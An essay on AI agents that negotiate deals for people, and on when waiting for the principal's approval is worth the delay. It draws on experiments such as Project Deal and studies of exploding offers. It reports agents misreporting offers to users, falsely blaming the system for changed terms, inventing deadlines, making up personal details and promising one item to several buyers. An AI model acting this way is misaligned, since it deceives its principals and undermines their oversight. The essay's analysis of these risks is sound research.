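# When waiting for human approval costs the gains of fast agreements made by AI agents

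## Why do agreements made by AI agents wait for people?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some agents negotiate for a person or organization, called the *principal*, by looking for a counterparty, trading offers and settling terms. Such an agent is the principal's *AI delegate*. Two delegates can settle in minutes what would take their principals a week of messages. If the principals have kept the right to approve or reject the agreement, it then waits for their decision.

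*Ratification* is the principal's approval of an agreement after the delegates have negotiated it and before it becomes permanently binding. The *approval window* is the time from when the delegates finish negotiating the text until the principal answers.

Suppose a nurse is looking for a flat. At ten in the morning her AI agent starts negotiating with a landlord's agent, and by four minutes past they have settled the rent, the moving date and who pays for new paint. The nurse is on shift until six. When she reads the terms after work, she notices that the moving date falls a week before her current lease ends, decides she can accept a week of double rent, and approves. The negotiation took four minutes and the wait for approval nearly eight hours. The deal went through, but the landlord could have let the flat to someone else in the meantime. If her agent had had the power to sign, though,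 nobody would have asked her about the double rent.

### What faster agreements could do

Many deals that would benefit both sides never happen because finding the other party and negotiating the terms costs more than the deal is worth. Economists call these costs transaction costs. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, points out that AI agents can in principle search, negotiate and measure much faster than people. He considers a car maker that buys a component whose design may change over time. Agents might write a far more detailed contract with an outside supplier than human buyers would have the patience for. But to do it well, they would need to know what the rest of the company is trying to achieve, and some employees who know this have reasons to distort what they share.

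An AI delegate is usually designed to consult the person it represents, its principal, both before and after bargaining. The principal says openly what they want, and the delegate asks questions where it is unsure. The delegate then bargains and returns with a proposal and an explanation of the downsides of pushing for more. The principal accepts the proposal or sends it back. The delegate returns early if something important comes up that it cannot confidently answer for its principal. In harder cases, a neutral system can sit between the delegates, hear from each side things that neither would tell the other, and search for terms that both would accept. This could matter most where there are many parties, since no human mediator can keep three hundred people's positions in mind at once.

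That design has known flaws. A party can sometimes gain by misleading even a neutral mediator. Nobody yet has the security that a high-stakes version would need, and a delegate may learn to please its principal instead of serving them. Cheap, confidential bargaining would also suit companies that want to fix prices. Still, the design includes ratification from the start, and the delegate's job ends with a proposal.

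Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents in negotiations (MIT Sloan, 2026). *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes an emerging layer of the economy where agents deal with one another "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". If that is right, the step most likely to disappear is asking the principal for approval.

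### Project Deal, a market without sign-off

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has run a market in which AI agents made deals without human approval. *Project Deal* (2026) took place in December 2025 among 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had a budget of $100. The agents then spent a week on the company's Slack, its internal messaging system, where they posted listings, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals. Once the market opened, no human could step in, and the agents did not consult their people during bidding wars.

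Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but only one run was real, with people exchanging the goods afterwards. In that run, the 69 agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Participants later rated individual deals around 4 on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The odd deals are as informative as the totals. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, whose owner had told it to buy itself a present for under five dollars, chose 19 ping-pong balls. Two agents arranged for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. The visit took place, although one of the agents had made up details about moving house during the conversation.

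Every agent in the real run used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, so the snowboard cannot be blamed on a weaker model. In two of the other runs, Anthropic gave each participant an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, without telling them. When an item sold in both of those runs, once through each model, the Opus agent got $3.64 more on average, and the median item cost $12. One person's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

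The participants did not notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and of Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. This casts doubt on the idea that human approval would filter out bad deals, because people who read the terms afterwards and saw nothing wrong would presumably have approved them too. The evidence is not conclusive, since rating a deal in a survey is different from deciding whether to give up something you own.

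The experiment shows that delegates can find and close ordinary deals over real goods for real people after a short interview. But it is limited evidence about working without ratification, because the stakes were about $22 a deal, the traders were colleagues who had volunteered, and the worst recorded outcome was that someone ended up with a spare snowboard. There was also time to ask for approval. Each deal has two sides, so sign-off would have meant five or six questions per person over the week, which most people could have managed. Anthropic left the humans out to see what the agents would do, and notes in a footnote that this "doesn't reflect how we think agents should be deployed in the real world".

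### Why people keep the last word

The most practical reason is that agents misjudge what their people want, as the snowboard suggests. Anthropic tested this more carefully in a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), where employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its person's on 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls that surprisingly good for so short a conversation, and perhaps it is, but random guessing would get 50%. The agents traded well. The market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented, which better bargaining does not fix.

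A person who stays involved can supply some of what is missing. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 simulated negotiations across seven bargaining games and eight models. In one condition, the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In the other, it could consult the user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. If the user refused, bargaining continued. Parties whose user was involved earned 13.7% more on average.

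The gain depended heavily on what the user contributed. It fell to 7.0% when the simulated user gave real answers in the opening conversation and only stock replies after that, and it disappeared when the user answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you". Unthinking approval added nothing, at least in these games. The games limited the number of turns but not the time, and the simulated user was always available, so Pan and colleagues measured the value of human involvement without any loss from waiting.

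They also found a weakness in the check itself. The users in these games could not see what the two agents wrote to each other, so they had to rely on their own agent's report. In about 13% of negotiations, the agent misreported the state of the talks or left out an important alternative. The rate ranged from 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so it is probably not the same for all AI delegates. But approval based on a false summary is a weak check. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, a set of tests for agents that bargain on behalf of made-up principals, Liu (2026) concludes that reaching an agreement does not show that the agent represented its principal faithfully.

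Consent is a separate reason to wait, and it would apply even if agents never misread the people they act for. The nurse will pay the rent and live in the flat, and correctly predicting that she would say yes is not the same as her saying it. People can consent in advance, as the employees in Project Deal did when they gave their agents instructions and a budget, but that consent covers only what the instructions cover. People don't think to tell an agent not to buy a snowboard they already own, and the larger the agreement, the more terms it will contain that the principal had not considered.

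Accountability is another reason agreements wait for people. Bryan asks who will sign a 20,000-page contract that covers more contingencies than any human could understand, and whether a person who must sign it should be liable for something they cannot fully read. A signature gives courts, shareholders or voters somebody to hold responsible, which is a good reason to insist on one. But a signatory who cannot follow the text takes the blame without having had much choice. Bryan also asks how the other side can know that an agent represents the party it claims to. Asking that party to confirm is an old and fairly reliable way to find out.

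### An old gap at a new size

Human negotiators had to wait for approval before AI agents did. Ambassadors sign treaties that a parliament votes on months or years later, and union negotiators agree terms with an employer and then put them to a ballot. In both cases, the negotiators know that their counterparts cannot fully bind the people they represent. Pan and colleagues cite psychological research going back to 1974 which suggests that human representatives bargain differently when the people they represent are involved, and later work which suggests that this involvement can also affect how often representatives behave improperly.

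Approval now takes up a much larger share of the total time. When a union bargains for four months and ballots its members for three weeks, the ballot is a small part of the whole. The nurse's approval window was about 120 times as long as the negotiation before it. Faster delegates would barely have helped her, because she would still have answered at six if they had finished in four seconds instead of four minutes.

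Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Diario TI explains in *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* that this count adds up the running time of agents and their sub-agents and leaves out any wait longer than half an hour, so it does not mean that the agents did six times the work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck.

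Press accounts of the same study differ on how much of the delay is human. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input, while Diario TI reports that this waiting takes up about 80% of all the time in interactive sessions. The second claim is more striking, but on either reading the agents spend a lot of time waiting for people. They were mostly writing code and documents, at a company that sells them. A programmer who answers late usually finds the code unchanged, but a counterparty to an agreement may not wait.

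The nurse's eight-hour wait is worthwhile if reading the terms is likely to save her more than the delay is likely to lose her. The loss could be large when offers expire, when markets move, in crises, and in races where a pause gives the other side time to get ahead. Three devices are meant to let parties act sooner while the principal still decides. Under provisional application, the parties carry out an agreement before ratification. A smaller interim agreement can hold while the main one waits. Default expiry ends an arrangement on a set date unless the principal approves it.

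## When does waiting cost more than the human check is worth?

Whether the nurse was right to wait depends on how likely the deal was to be good, what she stood to gain or lose, how well she spots a bad deal, and how likely the flat was to be gone by six o'clock. A small model, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how these factors combine.

### Acting now or waiting

Suppose a delegate has settled the terms of a deal. With probability *p* the deal is good for the principal and brings a gain *V*. Otherwise it is bad and brings a loss *L*. If the delegate signs at once, the average result is

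*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*

The delegate could instead send the terms to the principal. Reviewers miss things, so let *c*, the *catch rate*, be the share of bad deals that the reviewer recognises and rejects. A rejected deal brings neither gain nor loss. The deal may also have gone by the time the answer comes, so let *s*, its *survival*, be the probability that it is still available. Waiting is then worth, on average,

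*s* × [*pV* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*]

Suppose 95 of every 100 deals a delegate makes are good. A good deal brings 100, a bad one loses 500, and the reviewer catches four bad deals in five. Signing at once is worth an average of 95 − 25 = 70 per deal. Waiting is worth 95 − 5 = 90 if the deal is certain to survive, so the check adds 20. Waiting is better as long as *s*, the chance that the deal survives the wait, is above 70/90, or about 78%.

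To convert that into hours, suppose half of the deals are gone after 24 hours and the risk of losing one is the same in every hour. Then 78% of deals would remain after 8.7 hours. An eight-hour wait like the nurse's would barely be worthwhile, at 71.4 compared with 70 without waiting.

The answer depends heavily on how much a bad deal costs:

| Loss from a bad deal | Value of acting now | Value of waiting if the deal survives | Survival needed | Longest wait that pays (half-life of 24 hours) |
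| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90 | 94 | 96% | 1.5 hours |
| 500 | 70 | 90 | 78% | 8.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 45 | 85 | 53% | 22 hours |
| 1,500 | 20 | 80 | 25% | 48 hours |
| 3,000 | −55 | 65 | any | no limit |

In the last row, signing without approval loses 55 on average. Walking away would be better, and a lapsed deal is no worse than walking away, so waiting for approval is better than signing however fast the offer decays. With these odds, signing without approval breaks even on average when a bad deal loses 1,900.

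A better delegate changes the longest worthwhile wait more than a better reviewer does. In the 500 row, that wait would grow only from 8.7 hours to 10.6 if the reviewer caught every bad deal, and it would shrink to 4.6 if they caught two in five. If 99 deals in 100 were good instead of 95, it would fall to 1.4 hours.

A principal will find it hard to tell those two delegates apart, because a delegate that makes one bad deal in twenty still has a better than one-in-three chance of making twenty good ones in a row. Someone who stops checking after a good run may be right to, but the run is weak evidence that the delegate is reliable.

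### Why irreversible deals favour waiting

Economists worked on a version of this problem long before AI agents. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their argument with two periods. In each, a planner either develops the land or preserves it, and development is permanent. The land's value in the second period is unknown during the first but known by the second.

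One planner decides for both periods today, using the average of the possible values. Another preserves the land for now and decides the rest once the value is known. The second planner can't do worse on average over the second period, because she can ignore what she has learned and do what the first would have done. Her advantage, the *option value* of waiting, is the average result of choosing after learning minus the result of the best choice made in advance. In the example with a loss of 500, that is 90 − 70 = 20. With a loss of 3,000 it is 65, since the best choice in advance is to refuse the deal and get nothing.

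Fisher points out that this kind of option value exists even for a planner who isn't cautious and cares only about averages.

The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision that looks sound. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 today, so building it now brings a profit of $300. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises. Averaged over both outcomes, that plan is worth $386 today, which is $86 more than building now, even though the firm gives up a year of sales.

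Fisher shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value is formally the same as the one in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's later work on investment. He also insists that postponing a decision has value only if the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD likewise includes option value in a cost-benefit calculation only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. An approval window in which nobody reads the terms meets the first two conditions but offers no chance to learn. In the model, *c* is then zero, and any risk of losing the deal makes waiting a loss.

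Irreversibility matters because a person who learns afterwards that a deal is bad can't undo it. If the nurse could cancel the lease free of charge within a week, her agent could sign at four minutes past ten and she could do her reading that evening. *L* would then be close to zero. Whether an agreement can safely start before approval depends on how much of the loss a party can recover by stopping a bad deal late.

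Waiting may be irreversible too. Arrow and Fisher's land is still there in the second period, but the nurse's flat may not be. Pindyck allows for such cases, as when a competitor may be about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or a patent may be about to expire. The more costly it is to delay, the less irreversibility should affect the decision. One therefore has to compare the possible loss from signing with the possible loss from waiting. Missing an ordinary deal loses at most the gain it would have brought, here 100, while a bad deal can lose many times that.

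That comparison favours waiting only if the principal can tolerate having no deal. Suppose the principal loses 1,000 without a deal, because the alternative is a strike or a shooting war. In the last row of the table, with survival at 80%, waiting loses about 180 on average, counting both the deals that lapse and those the reviewer turns down, while signing without approval loses 55. The claim that no speed of decay can justify acting without approval holds for flats and widgets, where the parties can look for another deal.

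### What a reviewer catches

None of this helps much without some idea of the catch rate. The closest thing to evidence on this for AI delegates is Pan and colleagues' simulated negotiations, where involved users raised payouts and passive ones did not.

Pan and colleagues then checked how much of the gain came from the final approval. With four of their eight models, they kept the user available for consultation throughout but let the deal close as soon as an agent accepted it. The gain over having no user was 22.5%, compared with 24.0% for the same models and games when the user also had to approve the deal. Nearly all of the user's contribution therefore came before the agents reached an agreement.

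A conversation before or during bargaining improves the deal without lengthening the wait after the text is settled. In the model, it raises *p* and *V* and leaves *s* unchanged.

But these games are a poor test of a veto. None included the rare deal that loses five or thirty times what a normal one earns, which is where a veto would be worth most. And a refusal only sent the agents back to negotiating, whereas in practice it might end the deal.

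The approval step also gave agents another chance to mislead their users. Agents did so in 13.4% of these runs with the step and 4.3% without it, probably because without it they had one fewer report to get wrong. Letting users read all the messages between the two agents did not make the agents more accurate, and the rate was 13.9%. This rate counts what agents wrote, not how often users with the transcript noticed.

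In one run, the user did notice that the agent had misreported an offer. The agents were dividing books, hats and a ball, and the other side offered the user two hats. The user's agent reported an offer of two hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. The software running the game then attached the recorded terms to the request for consent, and the user saw that the ball was missing and refused.

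The refusal worked, but the agent, which had already spotted its own error, told the user that the system had changed the terms. The user believed it and asked to go ahead with an allocation that the other side had never offered. This is a single case, but it suggests that a reviewer who sees the actual text will catch more than one who reads only the agent's summary.

Agents sometimes also pushed their users to hurry for no reason. One told its user that it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, in a game with no time limit. Unfounded pressure like this occurred in 2.5% of all runs with an involved user and in 12.1% of those with Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate is low, but a user can often only estimate whether an offer will survive the wait by asking the agent. An agent that exaggerates how soon an offer will vanish makes skipping the check look sensible. A deadline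 set by the other side is even harder to verify.

Pan and colleagues picked GPT-5.6 Terra to play the users after testing how well several models understood the proposed terms. A tired nurse would probably notice less in those terms than the model did.

### Good deals that people turn down

The model so far has a reviewer who misses some bad deals but never refuses a good one. Real people do both. If *w* is the share of good deals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, waiting is worth

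*s* × [*p*(1 − *w*)*V* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*L*]

In the example with a loss of 500, a reviewer who turns down one good deal in ten cuts the longest worthwhile wait from 8.7 hours to 4.8. If the reviewer turns down a little over one in five, the check is worthless even when the answer comes instantly, because good deals are so much more common than bad ones that the gains lost by rejecting some of them outweigh the losses avoided by catching bad ones.

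In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with good proposals from an AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips, and each player had a private value for each colour. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An *advisor* recommended a move, which the player could accept or change. A *coach* commented on a move that the player had drafted. A *delegate* made the move itself whenever the player chose to hand over the turn, and the player could not veto it.

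In an earlier study, groups without any AI captured 53.7% of the greatest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate scored 8.4 points higher, compared with 2.6 points for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor. The delegate's advantage would be statistically significant as a single comparison, but it was not after Zhu and colleagues corrected for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). The earlier study is also an imperfect baseline because different people took part at a different time.

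In games with the advisor, accepted trades that started from an AI proposal created more value for the two traders than those the players devised themselves (3.20 against 2.68). Yet players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the advisor, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. With the coach, they kept their first decision to accept or reject 96% of the time. Zhu and colleagues call this the "human filter".

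This result is weaker support for letting agents sign than it seems, because the experiment removed most of the reason to have a reviewer. Unlike the agent that bought the second snowboard, the AI could not misjudge what people wanted, because the software gave it each player's exact chip values. The human filter had few bad deals to catch, so it could do little except harm. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that smaller, more even trades may build trust between people who will meet again, which a nine-turn game could not reward.

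Players also had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the AI took 10.55 seconds on average to respond. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this led players using the advisor or coach to make quick moves of their own instead of waiting for advice or thinking about it. They didn't vary the delay, so nobody knows how much it mattered. If they are right, time pressure both puts the deal at risk and makes the review worse, lowering *c* and raising *w* just when waiting does the most harm.

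### Being asked, and being asked again

When Zhu and colleagues asked the players which help they would choose next time, 44% picked the advisor and 19% the delegate, even though groups did best with the delegate. The other 21% who answered differently wanted no AI. One player who preferred the advisor explained, "I still have full control".

Some of this may reflect distrust of the AI rather than a wish to decide for oneself, since the instructions deliberately left out how well it played. But if people value being asked, they gain something from waiting even when the deal falls through. If the nurse would give up 10 to have the final say on her home, her longest worthwhile wait rises from 8.7 hours to 14. Where the principal is a parliament or the membership of a union, one can argue that no such amount exists, and then the formulas don't apply.

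The model also treats each deal in isolation. A landlord who has waited eight hours for an answer three times may offer the fourth flat to somebody else first, and *s* for the current deal doesn't include that loss. But a delegate that asks learns something about what its principal wants from every refusal. If it signs without asking, it finds out about its mistakes only when the losses arrive, if at all. Reviewing also takes time, and a person who reads one agreement a week will catch a larger share of the mistakes than a person who reads forty a day.

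The formula also assumes that good and bad deals are equally likely to survive the wait, which may not be true. A landlord who has agreed to too low a rent has a reason to withdraw, while one who is charging too much will keep the offer open until evening. If so, the deals still open at six o'clock are worse on average than those the delegate settled in the morning, and the formula underestimates the loss from waiting.

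Finally, the agent can reconsider whether to act while it waits for an answer. If the risk of losing the deal is the same in every hour, the time already spent waiting is irrelevant. A figure of 8.7 hours therefore means that, at any moment, the agent should keep waiting if it expects an answer within the next 8.7 hours, not that it should sign once 8.7 hours have passed. If the nurse's shift overruns and she will be free at eight instead of six, the agent has only two more hours to wait at six, so it should keep waiting.

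*Electric Elves*, an early system of software assistants described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), worked along these lines for more than six months at a research institute of the University of Southern California. Each user had an assistant named Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and found people to give presentations. Friday had to decide when to act and when to hand the decision to its user, who might not respond. It used a Markov decision process, a method for planning a sequence of choices with uncertain results, and often passed control back and forth several times before a matter was settled. Its builders report that it made many thousands of these decisions, which they judged consistently sensible, though a bad one led to little worse than a missed meeting or the wrong lunch.

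## Is the deadline real, or did the other side invent it?

The calculations above take the chance that a deal survives the wait as given, but the other side often has a hand in it.

Some deadlines come from events outside the negotiation. The nurse's current lease ends on a fixed date, a university term starts in September, and a failing company may need a rescuer before the markets open. Others exist only because the other side announced them. If the landlord's agent offers the flat until noon, the only change at noon is that the landlord withdraws the offer.

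A principal can roughly tell whether a deadline is real by asking what the other side would lose by leaving the offer open until the evening. A landlord with a second tenant coming to view the flat at one o'clock would lose something, but one with nobody else interested would lose nothing and would probably still take the nurse's yes at six. He might turn down a late answer he would have liked to accept, though, so that later tenants believe his deadlines. An invented deadline can therefore also lose the principal a deal.

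Approving faster helps the principal when an event sets the deadline, but when the counterparty chose the deadline, it may only lead to a shorter one next time.

### How an exploding offer works

An *exploding offer* expires unless the recipient accepts it within a short time set by the party making it. The time limit keeps the recipient from comparing the offer with later ones. A job candidate who expects three offers over the next month can compare them if the first stays open that long. If the first expires tonight, she has to accept or decline it without knowing whether the other two will come.

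An employer that wants to keep a candidate from comparing offers has to set a deadline that falls before rival offers arrive but leaves her enough time to accept. A person might need time for a phone call or a night's sleep, but an AI delegate with the power to sign can answer in seconds, so the deadline can be almost immediate. The landlord's agent could give the nurse's agent one minute, which is too short to hear back from many other landlords.

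If the landlord knows that only the nurse can accept, and that she is on shift until six, a one-minute deadline would lose him a tenant. A principal who openly keeps the final decision may therefore get longer deadlines than one who has delegated it. This follows from the incentives, but tests with AI agents might not confirm it.

### Three sets of rules in the laboratory

Much of what economists know about exploding offers comes from the hiring of young professionals. By the early 2000s, American hospitals were making such offers to future gastroenterologists up to two years before the job began. In *Market Culture*, Niederle and Roth (2009) tested which rules might stop this.

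Each of their experimental markets had five firms and six applicants, played by students at Harvard Business School. Firms had a quality from 1 to 5 and applicants a quality from 1 to 6. A firm could hire one applicant, and both then earned the product of their qualities, so if the best firm hired the best applicant, each earned 30 points. But nobody knew the applicants' qualities at the start. Each applicant received a random score in the first, fourth and seventh of nine periods, and the totals decided their ranking, so a firm that hired in the first period had seen only one of the three scores.

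In one version, firms could make exploding offers, which expired unless the applicant accepted them in the same period, or open offers, which the applicant could hold until the end. Any acceptance was final. In a second, firms could make only open offers. In a third, firms could again make either kind, but an applicant who had accepted an offer could switch to a better one for a fee of one point. Groups played 20 markets in a row. The table gives results for the last five, when behaviour had settled. Its last column compares what the players earned with the most they could have earned.

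| Rules | First hire after one score | First hire after two scores | First hire after all three | Share of the greatest possible earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploding offers, final acceptance | 71% | 29% | 0% | 93% |
| Open offers only | 0% | 23% | 77% | 96% |
| Exploding offers, applicant may switch | 30% | 10% | 60% | 98% |

In the first five markets, firms hired at about the same time in all three versions. With experience, they learned to wait in the two versions where waiting was safe.

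Assigning applicants to firms at random would already have achieved 75%, so the gap between 93% and 98% is larger than it looks. The best firm earned 16% less under exploding offers than under open ones, while the second-weakest firm earned 45% more. A market may struggle to agree to abolish exploding offers if its weaker employers benefit from them. The 98% is the least certain of the three figures, because Niederle and Roth left out one session where an applicant never accepted an offer. With that session included, the advantage over exploding offers is no longer significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.07).

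Someone who turns down an early exploding offer is betting that she will rank well and that good firms will still have places later. Once even a few applicants accept early, good firms lose people they would have wanted, so they start making early offers too. Refusing then becomes riskier for everyone else.

Firms kept making exploding offers, which expire quickly, even when applicants could accept one and later switch. In each of the last five markets, at least two-thirds of firms made one. But a short deadline gained them little when applicants could back out, and they made far fewer early offers, about 12 per session over those markets compared with 44 when acceptance was final.

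Ratification gives a principal something similar. The nurse's agent can accept within the minute, subject to her approval, and she can still refuse at six. If the landlord will take a conditional yes, she doesn't have to decide by his one-minute deadline.

### A date before which nobody has to answer

American graduate schools have discouraged early deadlines since the mid-1960s. Under the current Council of Graduate Schools' *April 15 Resolution* (2026), a student doesn't have to accept or decline an offer of funding before 15 April, and a university that sets an earlier deadline violates the resolution's intent. A student who accepts early may change their mind and need not formally decline until 15 April, though the Council encourages them to let the university know as a courtesy. After that date, they have to withdraw in writing. The resolution covers tuition support, fellowships, traineeships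 and assistantships, but not admission itself.

The April 15 Resolution sets no penalty for universities that break the rule, so its force depends on how many of them sign and follow it. More than 350 had signed by 2009. The Council of Graduate Schools' board approved the current wording on 10 April 2026, and the Council's *Sign Onto the April 15 Resolution* required universities that had signed before then to sign again.

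The gastroenterologists copied this rule when they set up a *match*, a clearinghouse that assigns trainees to hospitals from ranked lists. Many hospitals wanted to wait for the match but feared their competitors wouldn't. The doctor leading the reform summed up their attitude as "if they cheat, then I will too". The professional bodies then declared that any applicant who had accepted an early offer could resign it and enter the match. In June 2006, 121 of the 154 eligible programmes took part and filled 98% of the positions they offered. Niederle and Roth credit the new rule with part of this success, because an early offer no longer took a candidate off the market for good.

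A rule that lets people wait can remove the incentive to rush them, provided the other side knows about it. For example, a marketplace for AI agents could declare that no agreement above a certain size binds a person until 24 hours after their agent accepts it. The other side would then gain very little by setting a one-minute deadline.

### Where a waiting rule fails

The right to change your mind only helps if you are willing to use it. In 2002, a large majority of US federal appeals judges voted to stop hiring law students as clerks until after Labor Day 2003, about a year later than had become usual. Hiring did move later, but many judges started early, and more judges than before made offers that expired immediately. In a later survey, students most often said they had accepted an offer on the first day judges were allowed to make one. Law students almost never go back on a promise to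 a federal judge, so even rushed acceptances were final.

A waiting rule also fails when the side making the offer has only one place to give and other candidates who would answer at once. Hospitals training new doctors could not exceed their number of positions, so they had to make offers one at a time. While one candidate thought it over, the next might accept a job elsewhere. In the 1940s, the profession tried policies that kept offers open for longer, but they caused so much congestion that a central match eventually replaced them. Graduate schools have less of this problem because they admit many students and can manage with a class that is slightly too large or too small.

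A landlord with one flat is in the hospital's position. If ten other tenants' agents can sign immediately and the nurse's can't, he loses little by choosing one of the ten, so his short deadline may be an honest way to find out who is ready. The nurse's insistence on approving the deal protects her only if he prefers her to the others or if they have to wait too, and she can't make them wait on her own.

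### AI agents that take the first offer

As more people use AI delegates, it may become normal for an offer to have other takers who answer at once. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, simulated a market where customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents replied with proposals. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. The researchers estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor. It took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold difference.

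These agents stopped comparing proposals even though they had no deadline. In such a market, a business whose owner personally approves each proposal could lose to worse competitors that reply at once.

Choosing the first proposal doesn't hurt the customer if the proposals are equally good, but there is some indirect evidence of harm. Customers did worse when their agents saw a hundred search results than when they saw three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the habit of accepting early proposals contributed to the decline.

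All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with 2026 models. The closest newer work tests whether agents favour options that come first in a list. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose between hotels. Five small models picked the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with human shoppers and found that a listing's position affected the models' final choice mainly when the models ran at lower reasoning effort.

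These findings are encouraging, but they concern lists that an agent sees all at once, whereas proposals arrive one after another. In *Magentic Marketplace*, the stronger models were also little affected by list order, yet they still accepted the first proposal to arrive.

Training may help. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent faced three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent negotiated only with the buyer who had bid $10.50, though one of the others had a much larger budget. After reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, it quoted the list price of $34.99 to all three and watched who raised their bid. In the example transcripts, the trained agent captured 84.7% of the available gain, compared with 1.5% for the untrained one. A few transcripts can't show how often training works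 this well.

### Agents that lose track of time

When a deadline is real, an agent has to notice that it is approaching. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job contract within four, five or six minutes. The software deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it aloud. Agents running GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the remaining time.

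The same model negotiated well when the limit was a number of turns instead of seconds, closing at least 98% of deals. Other models varied, and the countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten configurations that Sehgal and colleagues tested.

The simulated speech accounts for some of the difficulty. Without simulated speech, GPT-5.1 agents nearly always reached a deal if they had two minutes or more. When they had 30 seconds, they closed 84% of deals with a countdown and 1% without one. Agents writing at full speed may therefore have trouble only with very short deadlines, but another agent could set deadlines that short.

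In another condition, Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a line at every turn telling the agents that the deadline was approaching and to act urgently. The line didn't say how much time was left, yet the agents closed more deals than they did with the true countdown.

The deadline in this experiment was real, so hurrying was sensible. But a counterparty could claim the same deadline when none exists. It is an open question whether an agent would then settle for worse terms. This matters to a principal whose delegate reports that the other side needs an answer now. The counterparty may have invented that claim, or the delegate may have, as Pan and colleagues sometimes found.

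Deadlines from an agent's own side can also make its promises less reliable. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated marketplace where agents trade on behalf of individuals, all five tested models tried more often to promise one item to several buyers when their instructions included sales targets and deadlines. Total attempts rose from 71 to 107, though the agents also made about a third more deals, so part of the increase reflects more trading. The instructions didn't ask them to break the rules. A buyer who gets a quick yes from such a seller may still lose the item to someone else.

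### Who may walk away during the wait

The nurse's approval at six is worth little if the landlord could leave at three. One possible rule lets either side withdraw until the principal approves. Another treats the approval as counting from when the delegates agreed, so a landlord who tried to withdraw at three would still be bound once the nurse said yes at six.

The first rule treats the two sides alike, but it lets the landlord keep the nurse as a fallback while he looks for someone better. The second protects her but puts him at a disadvantage, because he can't withdraw, while she can spend the afternoon looking at other flats and refuse his if she finds one she prefers. A landlord who understands this might ask for a higher rent, avoid tenants who need time to approve, or set a very short deadline to protect himself.

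The graduate schools' rule is closer to the second arrangement, since the student can wait or change their mind and the university isn't supposed to hurry them. Universities can do this because they make many offers at once. For a single flat, the delegates would do better to write the answer into the text, for example by stating that the landlord will hold the flat until seven, when the offer lapses. Otherwise the answer depends on whichever law governs the agreement, and neither the nurse nor the landlord is likely to know what that is.

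### Paying for time

The nurse could also buy a *paid option* from the landlord, which is the right to accept an offer on fixed terms until a set time. In the earlier example where a bad deal loses 500, an eight-hour wait is worth 71.4 if the nurse may lose the flat in the meantime and 90 if the landlord has to hold it, so the nurse gains by paying any fee below 18.6.

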